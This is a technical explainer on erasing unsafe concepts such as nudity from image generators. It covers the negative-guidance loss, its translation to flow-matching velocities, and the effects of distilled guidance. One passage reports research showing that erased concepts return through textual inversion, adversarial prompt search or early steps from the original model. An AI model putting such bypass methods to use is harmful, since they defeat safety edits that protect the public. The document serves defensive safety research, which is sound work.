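# Erasing concepts from guidance-distilled, few-step and flow-matching image generators

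## How these image generators work and how they differ

Concept erasure stops a trained image generator from producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style, while leaving its other output the same. It usually changes the model's weights, but it can instead change how the model samples. A developer could also remove the offending pictures from the training data and retrain the model, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper on erasure in newer generators, describes this as too expensive to be practical. Prompt filters cost less, but Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a disguised prompt, or one in another language, often gets past them.

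The best-known erasure method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), dates from 2023 and suits the generators of that time. Those models predicted noise and took dozens of steps to make an image. They followed the prompt closely only when the sampling program applied a correction, called guidance, from outside the model. Newer generators differ in up to three of these ways, but few differ in all three.

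### From noise to picture

These generators all work on latents, which are compressed versions of pictures, rather than directly on pixels. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller block of numbers, and a decoder that restores the picture. Generating a latent takes far less computation than generating pixels, and the decoder converts only the finished latent into a picture.

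Training starts from a clean latent x0 and a block of Gaussian noise x1 of the same size. In the newer models the two go into a simple mixture,

z = (1 − σ)x0 + σx1,

where the noise level σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives z, the noise level and a text prompt c. Its output is a guess about what went into the mixture.

In a flow-matching model the guess is a velocity, v = x1 − x0, which is the direction of the straight line from picture to noise. Flux, from the company Black Forest Labs, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, from Stability AI, both use this straight-line design, known as rectified flow. (Labels vary between papers: *FlowErase-RL* writes x0 for the noise.) To make a picture, the sampler starts at σ = 1 with nothing but noise, runs the network to get a velocity, and moves part of the way back along it:

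z_next = z − (σ − σ_next) · v(z, c).

When σ reaches 0, z is a clean latent. Before then, z − σv is the current estimate of that clean latent.

Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL predict the noise x1 instead of the velocity v. They mix the clean latent x0 with the noise as z = a·x0 + b·x1, where a² + b² = 1, and estimate the clean latent as (z − b·x̂1)/a, where x̂1 is the predicted noise. On the straight path, the predicted noise is z + (1 − σ)v, so either prediction can be calculated from the other. Unlike the velocity formula, however, the older models' formula for the clean latent divides by a, which is close to zero at high noise, so a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the estimated picture.

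Even when the training paths are straight, a single step is not enough, because a very noisy z is compatible with many pictures and a network trained on squared error predicts their average, which is a blur. The sampler therefore moves a short way, runs the network again on a slightly less ambiguous z, and repeats, following a path that bends. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* that the bending is worst at high noise. Patel and colleagues give 50 to 100 steps as the usual range for older models.

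Erasure methods obtain noisy latents in two ways. They can run the model's own sampler part of the way, which gives an on-policy latent, or add noise to a finished picture, which gives an off-policy latent. Ordinary training uses only off-policy latents, whereas sampling from pure noise produces only on-policy ones.

### Guidance from outside

A network trained like this follows its prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance is the standard remedy. At every step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with the null prompt ∅, an empty text, and combines the results:

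v_guided = v(∅) + ω(v(c) − v(∅)).

ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1, the null prediction v(∅) cancels out and only v(c) remains. Above 1, the formula extrapolates past v(c), further away from v(∅). Noise-predicting models use the same formula with noise in place of velocity. The difference δ = v(c) − v(∅) is the concept direction, and the ESD loss pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Guidance buys recognisable pictures at the price of variety. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, report figures for a model of small ImageNet pictures. Going from ω = 1 to ω = 5 raised its Inception Score, which rewards pictures that a classifier can place confidently in many different classes, from 44.8 to 224.7. Over the same range the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, went from 2.9 to 23.9, which is much worse.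 (Meng and colleagues write the formula as (1 + w)v(c) − w·v(∅), so their w is ω − 1. Several later papers do likewise, and the same quoted scale can mean slightly different things in two papers.)

Guidance also doubles the computation by running the network twice per step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large takes 28 steps by default, so one picture requires 56 passes through an eight-billion-parameter network.

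### Two things called distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network. For image generators, the word covers two procedures with different aims, so a model described as "distilled" could have been made with either one.

Guidance distillation removes the second pass but keeps the number of sampling steps the same. Meng and colleagues start the student as a copy of the teacher's prompt-conditioned network and add the guidance number as an input, which enters the network in much the same way as the noise level. The training program adds noise to real pictures, draws a guidance number at random from a range, computes the teacher's guided prediction with two passes, and trains the student to give that prediction in one. For Stable Diffusion, this took 3,000 updates.

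Flux dev is the prominent open example of a guidance-distilled model. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), a study of safety in fast generators, describes it as a distilled version of Flux Pro, whose weights Black Forest Labs keeps closed. Flux dev takes the guidance scale ω as an input and returns the guided velocity directly. It uses 50 steps by default, so it is not a few-step model.

Few-step distillation reduces the number of sampling steps to between one and eight. Meng and colleagues also did this, in a separate stage after guidance distillation, which may be partly why people confuse the two. They used progressive distillation, in which the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one and then becomes the teacher for the next round, so the step count halves each time. This works, but Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024), in *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis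 with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, note that a fast model generally needs five or more rounds and that errors accumulate from one to the next. The students used in erasure experiments were made with four other methods.

### How few-step students learn

**Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD)** is the method behind Stability AI's SD Turbo, SDXL Turbo and, according to Ziv and Sharif, SD3.5 Turbo. In the version published in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023), the student starts from pretrained weights, receives a real picture with noise added, and outputs a finished picture in one pass. Training uses two losses. The first comes from a discriminator, a network that trains alongside the student to distinguish the student's pictures from real ones. This loss falls as the student's pictures become harder to distinguish. For the second, the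 training program adds noise to the student's picture, has the frozen teacher denoise it, and penalises the distance between the student's picture and the teacher's version.

Most of the student's picture quality comes from the discriminator loss. Sauer and colleagues measured an FID of 20.8 for one-step pictures with the discriminator loss alone and 20.6 with both losses. With the teacher loss alone, the FID was 315.6, which means the pictures were useless. The finished student runs in one to four steps without outside guidance. When it takes more than one step, the sampler adds fresh noise to the estimated picture before each further step, as *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) explains.

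**Latent adversarial diffusion distillation (LADD)** keeps the discriminator but replaces real pictures with synthetic latents, which the teacher generates at a constant guidance scale (Sauer et al., 2024). The discriminator works on the teacher's internal features instead of pixels. The training program adds noise to a latent, runs the teacher on it, and feeds the resulting features to small discriminator networks. The argument for synthetic data is that generated pictures fit their prompts better than real photographs fit their captions. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in a common space, gives an average similarity of 0.29 between COCO photographs and their captions, against 0.35 for pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 generates from COCO prompts. With synthetic data, a separate teacher-matching loss brought no further gain, so the final recipe omits it. The first model produced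 with LADD, SD3-Turbo, generates images in four unguided steps. Flux schnell, the fast open model from Black Forest Labs, is publicly described as using LADD too.

ADD and LADD students imitate a guided teacher, so the effect of guidance ends up in their weights. Ziv and Sharif call this "bake-in". Unlike Flux dev, these students have no guidance number for the user to set.

**Consistency distillation** trains a network to predict the end of a sampling path. Every point on one path leads to the same picture, so the prediction should be the same wherever on the path the network starts. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023) used this method to produce the models in *Latent Consistency Models*. Training adds noise to a real picture, then uses the teacher to take one guided step towards lower noise. The student's prediction from the noisier point must match the prediction made from the cleaner point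 by a slowly updated average of the student's own weights. At zero noise, the design forces the output to equal the input, which stops the student from meeting this requirement with a constant answer. Real pictures serve only as starting points, and no loss compares the student's output with them. Luo and colleagues also feed the guidance scale in as an input, which combines guidance distillation and few-step distillation in a single stage. Training a model that works in two to four steps took 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with an estimated 45 GPU-days or more for the two-stage method of Meng and colleagues.

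**Shortcut consistency (SCFM)**, from Cai and colleagues, is specific to flow-matching models and tries to straighten the bent path. Take a noisy latent z₁, make a step of size d₁ to reach z₂, and consider a further step of size d₂. The student's velocity at z₁ must match the average over both steps,

v_target = (d₁·v(z₁) + d₂·v(z₂)) / (d₁ + d₂),

so that one long step lands where two short ones would have. For about 40% of each training batch the velocities on the right come from the frozen teacher, and for the rest from a running average of the student, which lets the steps grow longer while the teacher holds the direction. The whole change sits in a LoRA, a small trainable low-rank addition to the frozen weights.

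Cai and colleagues distilled Flux dev into a three-step version in under 24 A100 GPU-hours. They trained on noised real photographs with captions, and using just ten of the photographs gave results comparable to using the full set. This suggests that the photographs serve mostly as inputs for evaluating the teacher. The method does not change how the model handles guidance. A student of Flux dev keeps the guidance input, and a student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still needs two passes per step. As a result, the latter takes 3.7 seconds at eight steps, compared with 1.95 seconds for SD3.5 Turbo.

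### The models side by side

| Model | Network predicts | Guidance | Usual steps | Known teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL | noise | outside, two passes | 50 or more | none |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | velocity | outside, two passes | 28 | none |
| Flux dev | velocity | scale is an input, one pass | 50 | Flux Pro (for guidance) |
| SD Turbo | noise | in the weights | 1–4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
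| SDXL Turbo | noise | in the weights | 1–4 | SDXL |
| DreamShaper LCM, v7 and v8 | noise | in the weights; scale is an input in the original recipe | 2–4 | DreamShaper, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | velocity | in the weights | 4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Flux schnell | velocity | in the weights | 1–4 | undisclosed |
| Flux SCFM | velocity | scale is an input, one pass | 3–8 | Flux dev |

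"Few-step" and "flow-matching" are separate properties. SDXL Turbo and the latent consistency models need few steps but predict noise, while Flux dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large predict velocity but need many steps. Patel and colleagues developed an erasure method for few-step models and tested it on SD Turbo and the two DreamShaper models, which all predict noise, so their results do not directly cover Flux schnell, which predicts velocity. *FlowErase-RL* does use Flux schnell, but runs it for 12 steps with a guidance scale of 1.0, whereas Ziv and Sharif run it for four steps.

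Flux schnell is also a flawed test case because Black Forest Labs has not said that Flux dev was its teacher. Flux dev is the obvious guess, but comparing the two may not be comparing a student with its own teacher. Cai and colleagues measured how far each fast model's pictures lie from those of Flux dev, and at four steps Flux schnell was further off (a FID of 6.76) than their own student (4.50). If Flux schnell learned from some other model, that gap is not evidence against its recipe. Ziv and Sharif avoided the problem by applying the SCFM recipe to Flux dev themselves, which produced the Flux SCFM model in the table. They run it at four steps with a guidance scale of 5.

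The main results in Ziv and Sharif, Patel and colleagues, and *FlowErase-RL* do not cover newer open releases such as FLUX.2 and Z-Image-Turbo.

### Measuring what is gone and what is left

An erasure experiment needs prompts that normally produce the concept. For nudity, the usual set is I2P, which has 4,703 prompts. Many of them never mention nudity, so I2P is a fair test of whether a model produces it by accident but a weak test of how the model handles explicit requests. Ziv and Sharif found I2P not explicit enough for their purpose, so they used 1,000 prompts drawn at random from NSFW-56k, a subset they call NSFW-1k.

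A detector then checks each picture, and the unsafe rate is the share of pictures flagged. NudeNet is a convolutional network that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif count a picture as unsafe if it has at least one box from a fixed list of explicit parts, at a confidence threshold of 0.2. SD-Checker, which came with early releases of Stable Diffusion, computes a CLIP representation of the whole picture, compares it with a fixed set of unsafe concepts, and flags the picture if its similarity to any concept passes that concept's threshold.

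The two detectors tend to rank models in the same order, but they flag very different shares of pictures. On the NSFW-1k prompts, NudeNet flags 26% of the pictures from an unmodified Flux dev, and SD-Checker flags 61%. An unsafe rate is close to meaningless without the names of its detector and prompt set. Ziv and Sharif also report a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as unsafe if any of five pictures from different random seeds is flagged, since a determined user can try again.

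Patel and colleagues instead count all the exposed body parts NudeNet detects across a prompt set and report the percentage by which erasure lowers the total. On I2P, the total before erasure is 744 for DreamShaper LCM v8 and 308 for SD Turbo. One image can contribute several detections, so these totals can't be converted into rates of unsafe images. For celebrities, they use a face recogniser to check that it no longer recognises the erased person but still recognises other people.

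Experimenters use harmless prompts to compute the remaining measures, which concern everything that erasure should have left alone. HPSv2, a model trained on many human preferences between pictures, scores a picture together with its prompt. The CLIP score, mentioned earlier with LADD, is the similarity between picture and prompt. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.31 and 31 are the same result. FID compares whole collections of pictures and does not measure whether each picture fits its prompt, which is one reason Ziv and Sharif prefer HPSv2.

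LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing the features that a vision network extracts from them. In erasure work, these are usually images generated before and after the model is edited, from the same prompt and noise, so a lower value means the edit changed the image less. LPIPS measures only preservation, and an unedited model gets a perfect score of zero. A low LPIPS is therefore evidence for an erasure method only if the detection rate for the erased concept is also low.

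## The negative-guidance objective, from noise to velocity

Erased Stable Diffusion needs no pictures of the concept it removes. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) start with a trained model and a short phrase, such as "nudity" or a painter's name, and use the model's own response to that phrase as a training signal. They worked mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their formulas concern predicted noise. Ziv and Sharif list their loss as a component of many later fine-tuning methods, some of them for models that predict velocity.

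### From a probability to a target

The derivation begins with the pictures that the erased model ought to make. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x without a prompt, and let P(c|x) be the probability, according to the same model, that x shows the concept c. Gandikota and colleagues want a distribution in which a picture becomes rarer the better it matches the concept:

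P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η.

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. If picture A is 100 times as likely as picture B to show the concept, η = 1 divides the ratio of A's probability to B's by 100, and η = 3 divides it by a million.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real picture. A diffusion model does give access to their gradients, though. The gradient of the log probability, called the score, is the direction in which a small change makes a picture more probable. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction:

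∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η ∇log P(c|x).

The last term still calls for a classifier, and the model has none. Bayes' rule removes it. Since P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x), and P(c) is the same for every picture,

∇log P(c|x) = ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x).

The model can supply both terms on the right, one from a pass with the concept prompt and one from a pass with the null prompt. The remaining step is to replace scores with noise predictions. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023), in *All but One*, give the relation: predicted noise equals the score multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. Every score in the formula belongs to the same noise level, so the number cancels. With ε(c) and ε(∅) for the noise predicted with and without the concept prompt, the result is

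ε_target = ε(∅) − η(ε(c) − ε(∅)).

The ESD target is the classifier-free guidance formula with the scale ω set to −η, hence the name negative guidance. Like ordinary guidance, it starts at the null prediction, but it moves away from the prompt instead of towards it.

The derivation is loose in two places. First, it applies the ratio P/P(c|x)^η separately at every noise level, whereas adding noise to pictures drawn from P_new would give slightly different scores. Ordinary guidance makes the same approximation. Second, and more important for erasure, P_new describes pictures made without a prompt, but the training loss uses its score as the target for the prediction for the prompt c. If training succeeds, a user who types the concept's name should get roughly what the model would draw without a prompt, with the concept made unlikely. The loss contains no term for other prompts.

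### One training step

Training uses two copies of the model, identical at the start. One stays frozen, and the other receives the edits. Each step runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a noise level. Starting from pure noise, it runs the edited copy's sampler with the concept prompt until it reaches that level, which gives a partly denoised, on-policy latent z.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z twice, with c and with ∅, and the program combines the two predictions into the target.
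3. The edited copy predicts the noise in z with c. The loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the target, and one gradient step changes the edited copy's weights to reduce it.

In symbols, with a star for the frozen copy,

L = ‖ε(z, c) − [ε\*(z, ∅) − η(ε\*(z, c) − ε\*(z, ∅))]‖².

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one latent per step and a learning rate of 0.00001. Because the frozen copy computes the target, the difference between its concept and null predictions doesn't shrink during training, so the edited prediction can move past the null prediction. If the edited copy computed the target, the difference between its own predictions would shrink as training went on, the push away from the concept would shrink with it, and training would settle at the null prediction.

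In these older models, a good part of the erasing force comes from guidance applied during sampling. If training reaches its target and leaves the null prediction unchanged, the edited model's concept direction is −η times the original, and the sampler multiplies it by the guidance scale ω. At η = 1 and ω = 7.5, the scale Gandikota and colleagues used for their image-quality tests, the sampler moves 7.5 times as far from the concept as it would at ω = 1.

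Raising η erases more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three values of η, then generated images of ten kinds of everyday object with each model. At η = 1, nudity fell by 83% and a classifier's accuracy on the objects fell by 7%. The drops were 88% and 14% at η = 3, and 92% and 34% at η = 10. Going from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but made the loss of accuracy nearly five times as large, which explains why they use η = 1 for most of their results.

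### Which weights to train

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which use its words to update each part of the picture. The other layers, including self-attention between parts of the picture, do not receive the text directly. Gandikota and colleagues offer two variants of the method based on this division.

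ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the change depends on the words in the prompt. This suits erasing an artist's style, because the model should stop imitating Van Gogh on request without losing everything that resembles his work. In one study, 13 participants rated how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pictures from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those made after ESD-x averaged 1.12.

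ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention. These layers contribute to a concept even when the prompt does not mention it, so ESD-u also affects images whose prompts don't name the concept. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, traces of his style disappeared from other painters' styles too. This broader effect helps with nudity, because many I2P prompts produce nudity without asking for it. On the full I2P set, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, and ESD-u with η = 1 reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers retrained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417.

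Whole classes of object are harder to erase. Over ten classes, ESD-u lowered a classifier's accuracy on the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure was least effective for churches, where accuracy was still 54.2% because the edited model tended to remove the crosses but keep the building.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) later tested the two variants more severely in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried to bring them back. They used textual inversion, which searches for an artificial word that triggers the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for an adversarial prompt. In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest.

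| How often a classifier recognises the concept | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|
| Erased concept, ordinary prompt | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Erased concept, textual inversion | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Erased concept, UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| Erased concept, original model draws the first 10 steps | 54.8% | 36.9% |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 71.3% | 70.4% |

ESD-u is more robust on every test and does almost no extra damage to unrelated concepts. Neither variant removes the model's ability to draw the concept. Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD mostly redirects guidance, so that the concept's name no longer leads to the concept but the knowledge stays in the weights. They also tracked what the model drew for the erased name as the edit grew stronger. Under plain gradient ascent, which trains a model directly to make the concept less likely, the pictures kept moving away from the original.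 Under ESD, they moved towards what the model draws without a prompt and then changed little. The derivation of ESD starts from lowering the concept's probability, but the edited model behaves more like one that can no longer interpret the concept's name. This fits the loose step in the derivation, where the score of an unprompted distribution became the target for a single prompt.

### Dropping the negative term

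With η = 0, the target is ε(∅), so the edited model learns to respond to the concept's name as if the prompt were empty. Kim and colleagues used this target in safe self-distillation (SDD) in 2023. According to Hong and colleagues, Kim's group chose it because they thought the guidance term in ESD's target made training unstable. SDD also replaces the frozen copy with a slowly updated average of the edited model's weights.

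In tests by Hong and colleagues, both ESD and SDD distorted pictures and shifted their layout before the concept was fully erased. They attribute this to shared weights. The same network produces ε(c) and ε(∅), so training on one prediction can also change the other, and the null prediction affects every guided picture, whatever the prompt. Their loss trains only the difference between the two predictions and blocks gradients from flowing through the null prediction. Unlike the ESD loss, it also penalizes the null prediction for moving away from its original value.

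### The same loss in velocities

The ESD loss must be translated before it can apply to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The translation below is derived from the definitions of z and v and is not a published result.

The conversion from the previous section, z + (1 − σ)v, gives the noise that a velocity v implies. The two predictions in the concept direction share the same z, so z drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

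ε(c) − ε(∅) = (1 − σ)(v(c) − v(∅)) = (1 − σ)δ.

Substituting both expressions into the ESD target gives

ε_target = z + (1 − σ)[v(∅) − ηδ].

The square brackets hold the ESD target with velocity in place of noise. A model that predicts the velocity v(∅) − ηδ is therefore predicting exactly the noise that Gandikota and colleagues prescribe, and the target has not changed. The loss has, because each gap in noise is 1 − σ times the matching gap in velocity, and the loss squares it:

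noise loss = (1 − σ)² × velocity loss.

The factor is close to 1 for a nearly clean latent and falls to zero at pure noise. At σ = 1 the input is the noise, so predicting it leaves no room for error, while the velocity still depends on the picture the model predicts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 mixes picture and noise with weights a and b instead of 1 − σ and σ, but the same factor applies where a/b equals (1 − σ)/σ, because the two kinds of latent then differ only in overall scale.

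For example, suppose a velocity has only two components, with v(∅) = (1, 0), v(c) = (1.4, 0.3) and η = 1. The concept direction δ is (0.4, 0.3), and the target is (1, 0) − (0.4, 0.3) = (0.6, −0.3). Before training, the edited model still predicts (1.4, 0.3), so the gap is (0.8, 0.6) and the velocity loss is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0. This matches Ziv and Sharif's general result that the loss starts at ‖(η + 1)δ‖². The SDD target would be (1, 0), with a starting loss of 0.25.

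If the model makes these same two predictions at every noise level, the losses compare as follows.

| Noise level σ | Velocity loss | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The noise form weights a latent at σ = 0.2 sixteen times as heavily as one at σ = 0.8, while the velocity form weights them equally. Someone who takes an ESD program for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and swaps in a velocity model therefore shifts much of the training effort towards pure noise, perhaps without noticing. Common optimisers do not undo this shift. Adam, which Gandikota and colleagues used, rescales gradients by their recent size, which cancels a constant factor in the loss but not one that varies with the noise level.

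The argument from P_new gives a target at each noise level but doesn't determine how much each level should count, so neither weighting is the correct one. The noisy end may deserve attention, because in the test by Lu and colleagues, ten early steps from the original model were often enough to bring an erased concept back. A large part of the concept must therefore enter the picture at high noise. A developer who prefers the old balance can multiply the velocity loss by (1 − σ)², or draw fewer training latents at high noise.

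### Is ESD incompatible with flow models?

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compute new weights by formula, without training. They compare their method with ESD and three others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but leave ESD out on Flux. They write that ESD works on predicted noise while flow-matching models predict vector fields, "making ESD incompatible with these experiments". Their main comparison on Flux is therefore only with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which also edits weights by formula.

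This claim is wrong about the objective. The conversion takes a few lines of algebra, and other researchers have run the loss on such models. Ziv and Sharif write it directly in velocities and apply it to several models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux dev. On Flux dev, it cut the NudeNet unsafe rate on NSFW-1k from 26% to 6%. *FlowErase-RL* includes ESD as a baseline on Flux schnell, where it reduced NudeNet's count of exposed body parts on I2P from 602 to 419.

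Zhang and colleagues have a stronger case if "ESD" means the whole 2023 method, including its layers and settings. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no U-Net and no cross-attention layers. Their transformers join the text and the image into one sequence, and joint attention lets every element draw on every other. The text representation is no longer a fixed input but changes from layer to layer along with the image's, so the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u has no exact counterpart. The closest equivalent to ESD-x is to train only the weights that process the text elements. EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, trains LoRAs on some of these weights. Zhang and colleagues instead edit Flux's embedding layers and leave its attention unchanged.

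The settings do not carry over either. Gandikota and colleagues chose their learning rate for a U-Net and a noise loss, so there is no reason to expect it to suit a transformer and a velocity loss. Ziv and Sharif searched over the learning rate and η for the models they tested, and kept the combination that erased most while best preserving harmless pictures. *FlowErase-RL* took its remaining settings from each method's official defaults, and its appendix describes ESD as fine-tuning a U-Net that predicts noise, which cannot literally describe the run on Flux schnell. By itself, its weak ESD result is poor evidence against the objective, but Ziv and Sharif, who tuned the method, also found it much weaker on Flux schnell than on Flux dev.

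The null prediction, v(∅), needs the most thought. ESD assumes that it represents what the model does without a prompt. This is reasonable in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because classifier-free guidance requires joint training with and without prompts, and the sampler uses both predictions at every step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large works the same way. Flux dev does not, because its one-pass sampler doesn't use a null prediction. The assumption is even weaker for few-step students, since Ziv and Sharif point out that neither LADD nor SCFM trains the null prediction directly. All of these models will return some velocity for an empty prompt, and the ESD formula can be computed with it, but that velocity may not represent what the derivation assumes.

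### Signs and the direction of time

Papers on flow matching use different conventions for which end of the path is noise, so formulas copied between them can be wrong without raising an error. In *FlowErase-RL*, x0 is the noise and time t runs from noise to picture, so the velocity x1 − x0 points towards the picture. It equals −v in the notation used here, with t = 1 − σ. Ziv and Sharif write x1 for the noise, but at one point describe x1 − x0 as the direction of decreasing noise. By their own formula for z, it is the direction of increasing noise, so the sampler has to step in the opposite direction.

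Flipping the sign of every velocity in the ESD loss leaves the loss unchanged, because the target flips too and the squared distance stays the same. Mixing sign conventions, however, causes errors. In the convention of *FlowErase-RL*, the noise implied by a velocity u is z − t·u instead of z + (1 − t)·u, and the factor between the two losses is t² instead of (1 − t)². Using the wrong factor would put the weight at the wrong end of the path. The published loss formulas need checking too. The appendix of *FlowErase-RL* prints the EraseAnything loss with a squared length, which is a single number, subtracted from a velocity, which is a vector. The sign for any given model can be checked by adding a moderate amount of noise to a picture, running the model once and decoding z − σv. If the result looks noisier than the input, the velocity points the other way.

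## What built-in guidance does to the objective

The ESD loss assumes that the concept and null predictions are both unguided. This holds for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but not for Flux dev, whose single pass returns a velocity already guided at scale ω. Every prediction ESD uses on Flux dev is therefore guided.

### The concept direction grows with ω

Let v_raw stand for the velocities of the same model without guidance, and δ_raw for v_raw(c) − v_raw(∅). If guidance distillation has worked perfectly, Flux dev returns

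v(c, ω) = v_raw(∅) + ω·δ_raw.

With the null prompt in place of c, the difference is zero, so v(∅, ω) should equal v_raw(∅) whatever the value of ω. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives the concept direction that the ESD loss will use:

δ = v(c, ω) − v(∅, ω) = ω·δ_raw.

The ESD target v(∅) − ηδ then becomes v_raw(∅) − ηω·δ_raw. A nominal strength of η acts like ηω.

The two-number example from the previous section had v(∅) = (1, 0), a raw concept direction of (0.4, 0.3) and a target of (0.6, −0.3) at η = 1. At ω = 3.5, the concept direction is (1.4, 1.05) and the target moves to (−0.4, −1.05). Setting η to 1/3.5, or about 0.29, brings the target back to (0.6, −0.3).

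Whether a developer should make that correction depends on what the sampler does afterwards. In a model where guidance is applied outside the network, the edited network learns to predict (0.6, −0.3), and the sampler then extrapolates from the null prediction, (1, 0), at ω = 3.5. The result is (1, 0) + 3.5 × (−0.4, −0.3) = (−0.4, −1.05), the same target that Flux dev gets at η = 1.

| Setting | Target for the network | Velocity the sampler uses |
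|---|---|---|
| Outside guidance, ω = 3.5, η = 1 | (0.6, −0.3) | (−0.4, −1.05) |
| Built-in guidance, ω = 3.5, η = 1 | (−0.4, −1.05) | (−0.4, −1.05) |
| Built-in guidance, ω = 3.5, η = 0.29 | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.6, −0.3) |

So η = 1 on Flux dev is not an overdose by the standard of older models. Training now supplies the push that the sampler used to supply, and cutting η to 0.29 would produce weaker erasure in the finished picture than the 2023 method did. (This comparison follows from the formulas and is not a published result.)

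However, training has to move the network's prediction further. The prediction for the concept starts at (2.4, 1.05), and the starting loss at η = 1 is 12.25 instead of 1.0, larger by a factor of ω². Lowering η only partly offsets this, because the starting point has moved as well as the target. Even at η = 0, where the target is the null prediction, the loss starts at 3.06. A learning rate and number of steps that suit a model with outside guidance may therefore leave Flux dev short of its target.

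### Measured lengths

Ziv and Sharif measured how δ changes with ω. They added noise to real photographs, at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed δ for the word "nudity" on 1,000 of the resulting off-policy latents. Using real photographs avoids favouring any one model's style.

| Model | Length of δ at ω = 1 | Length of δ at the higher ω | Ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
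| Flux dev | 17.8 | 64.1 (ω = 3.5) | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Flux SCFM | 18.6 | 90.2 (ω = 5) | 4.8 | 5 |

Both ratios are within about 3% of the prediction. At the models' usual settings, δ is 1.4 times as long in Flux SCFM, the few-step student, as in its teacher, Flux dev. That is almost exactly the ratio of their guidance scales, 5/3.5 = 1.43, and at ω = 1 the two lengths are nearly equal. Few-step distillation by this method therefore added very little to the length of δ.

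### Does the null prediction stay put?

The derivation requires the null prediction to be the same at every ω. Ziv and Sharif publish the average lengths of both predictions in ten bands of noise level, which allow a partial check. These are four of the bands for Flux dev:

| Noise level σ | Null, ω = 1 | Null, ω = 3.5 | Concept, ω = 1 | Concept, ω = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 728.0 | 721.3 | 729.2 | 721.9 |
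| 0.4–0.5 | 710.0 | 723.1 | 708.5 | 722.6 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 728.0 | 754.2 | 727.7 | 755.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 688.5 | 706.2 | 690.5 | 732.0 |

Flux dev's prediction for an empty prompt (the null prediction) evidently depends on ω. Over all ten bands, its length changes by between −0.9% and +3.6%. These percentages are small, but so is δ, which is the difference between two long vectors. Between σ = 0.8 and 0.9, the null prediction's length grows by 26.2, so the prediction must have moved by at least that much, while the average raw concept direction is only 17.8 long.

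The scaling rule could still hold despite this. In the same band the concept prediction grows by 27.6, and if both predictions shifted in the same direction, the subtraction removes the shared part, but we can't confirm that they did from lengths alone. The match between 3.6 and 3.5 is also a fairly weak test, because a sideways shift barely changes a vector's length. If the null prediction moved by 15 at right angles to the concept direction, δ would grow only from the predicted 62.3 to about 64.1, which is the measured value.

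For the ESD loss, ηω is therefore a good guide to how far the target lies from the null prediction, but the null prediction itself is a less certain starting point. In Flux dev, the null prediction is the model's output without a prompt at one particular guidance setting. Caution matters most in the noisiest band, where the concept prediction grows by 41.5 and the null prediction by only 17.7.

### Training at ω = 1

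Flux dev accepts any guidance scale, so a developer can set ω to 1 during erasure, which returns δ to its raw length, and go back to 3.5 when generating pictures. Ziv and Sharif tried this when erasing nudity with EraseAnything, which combines the ESD loss with several others. They changed only the guidance scale used in training, and every model generated pictures at its usual setting. The unsafe rates below are for the NSFW-1k prompts.

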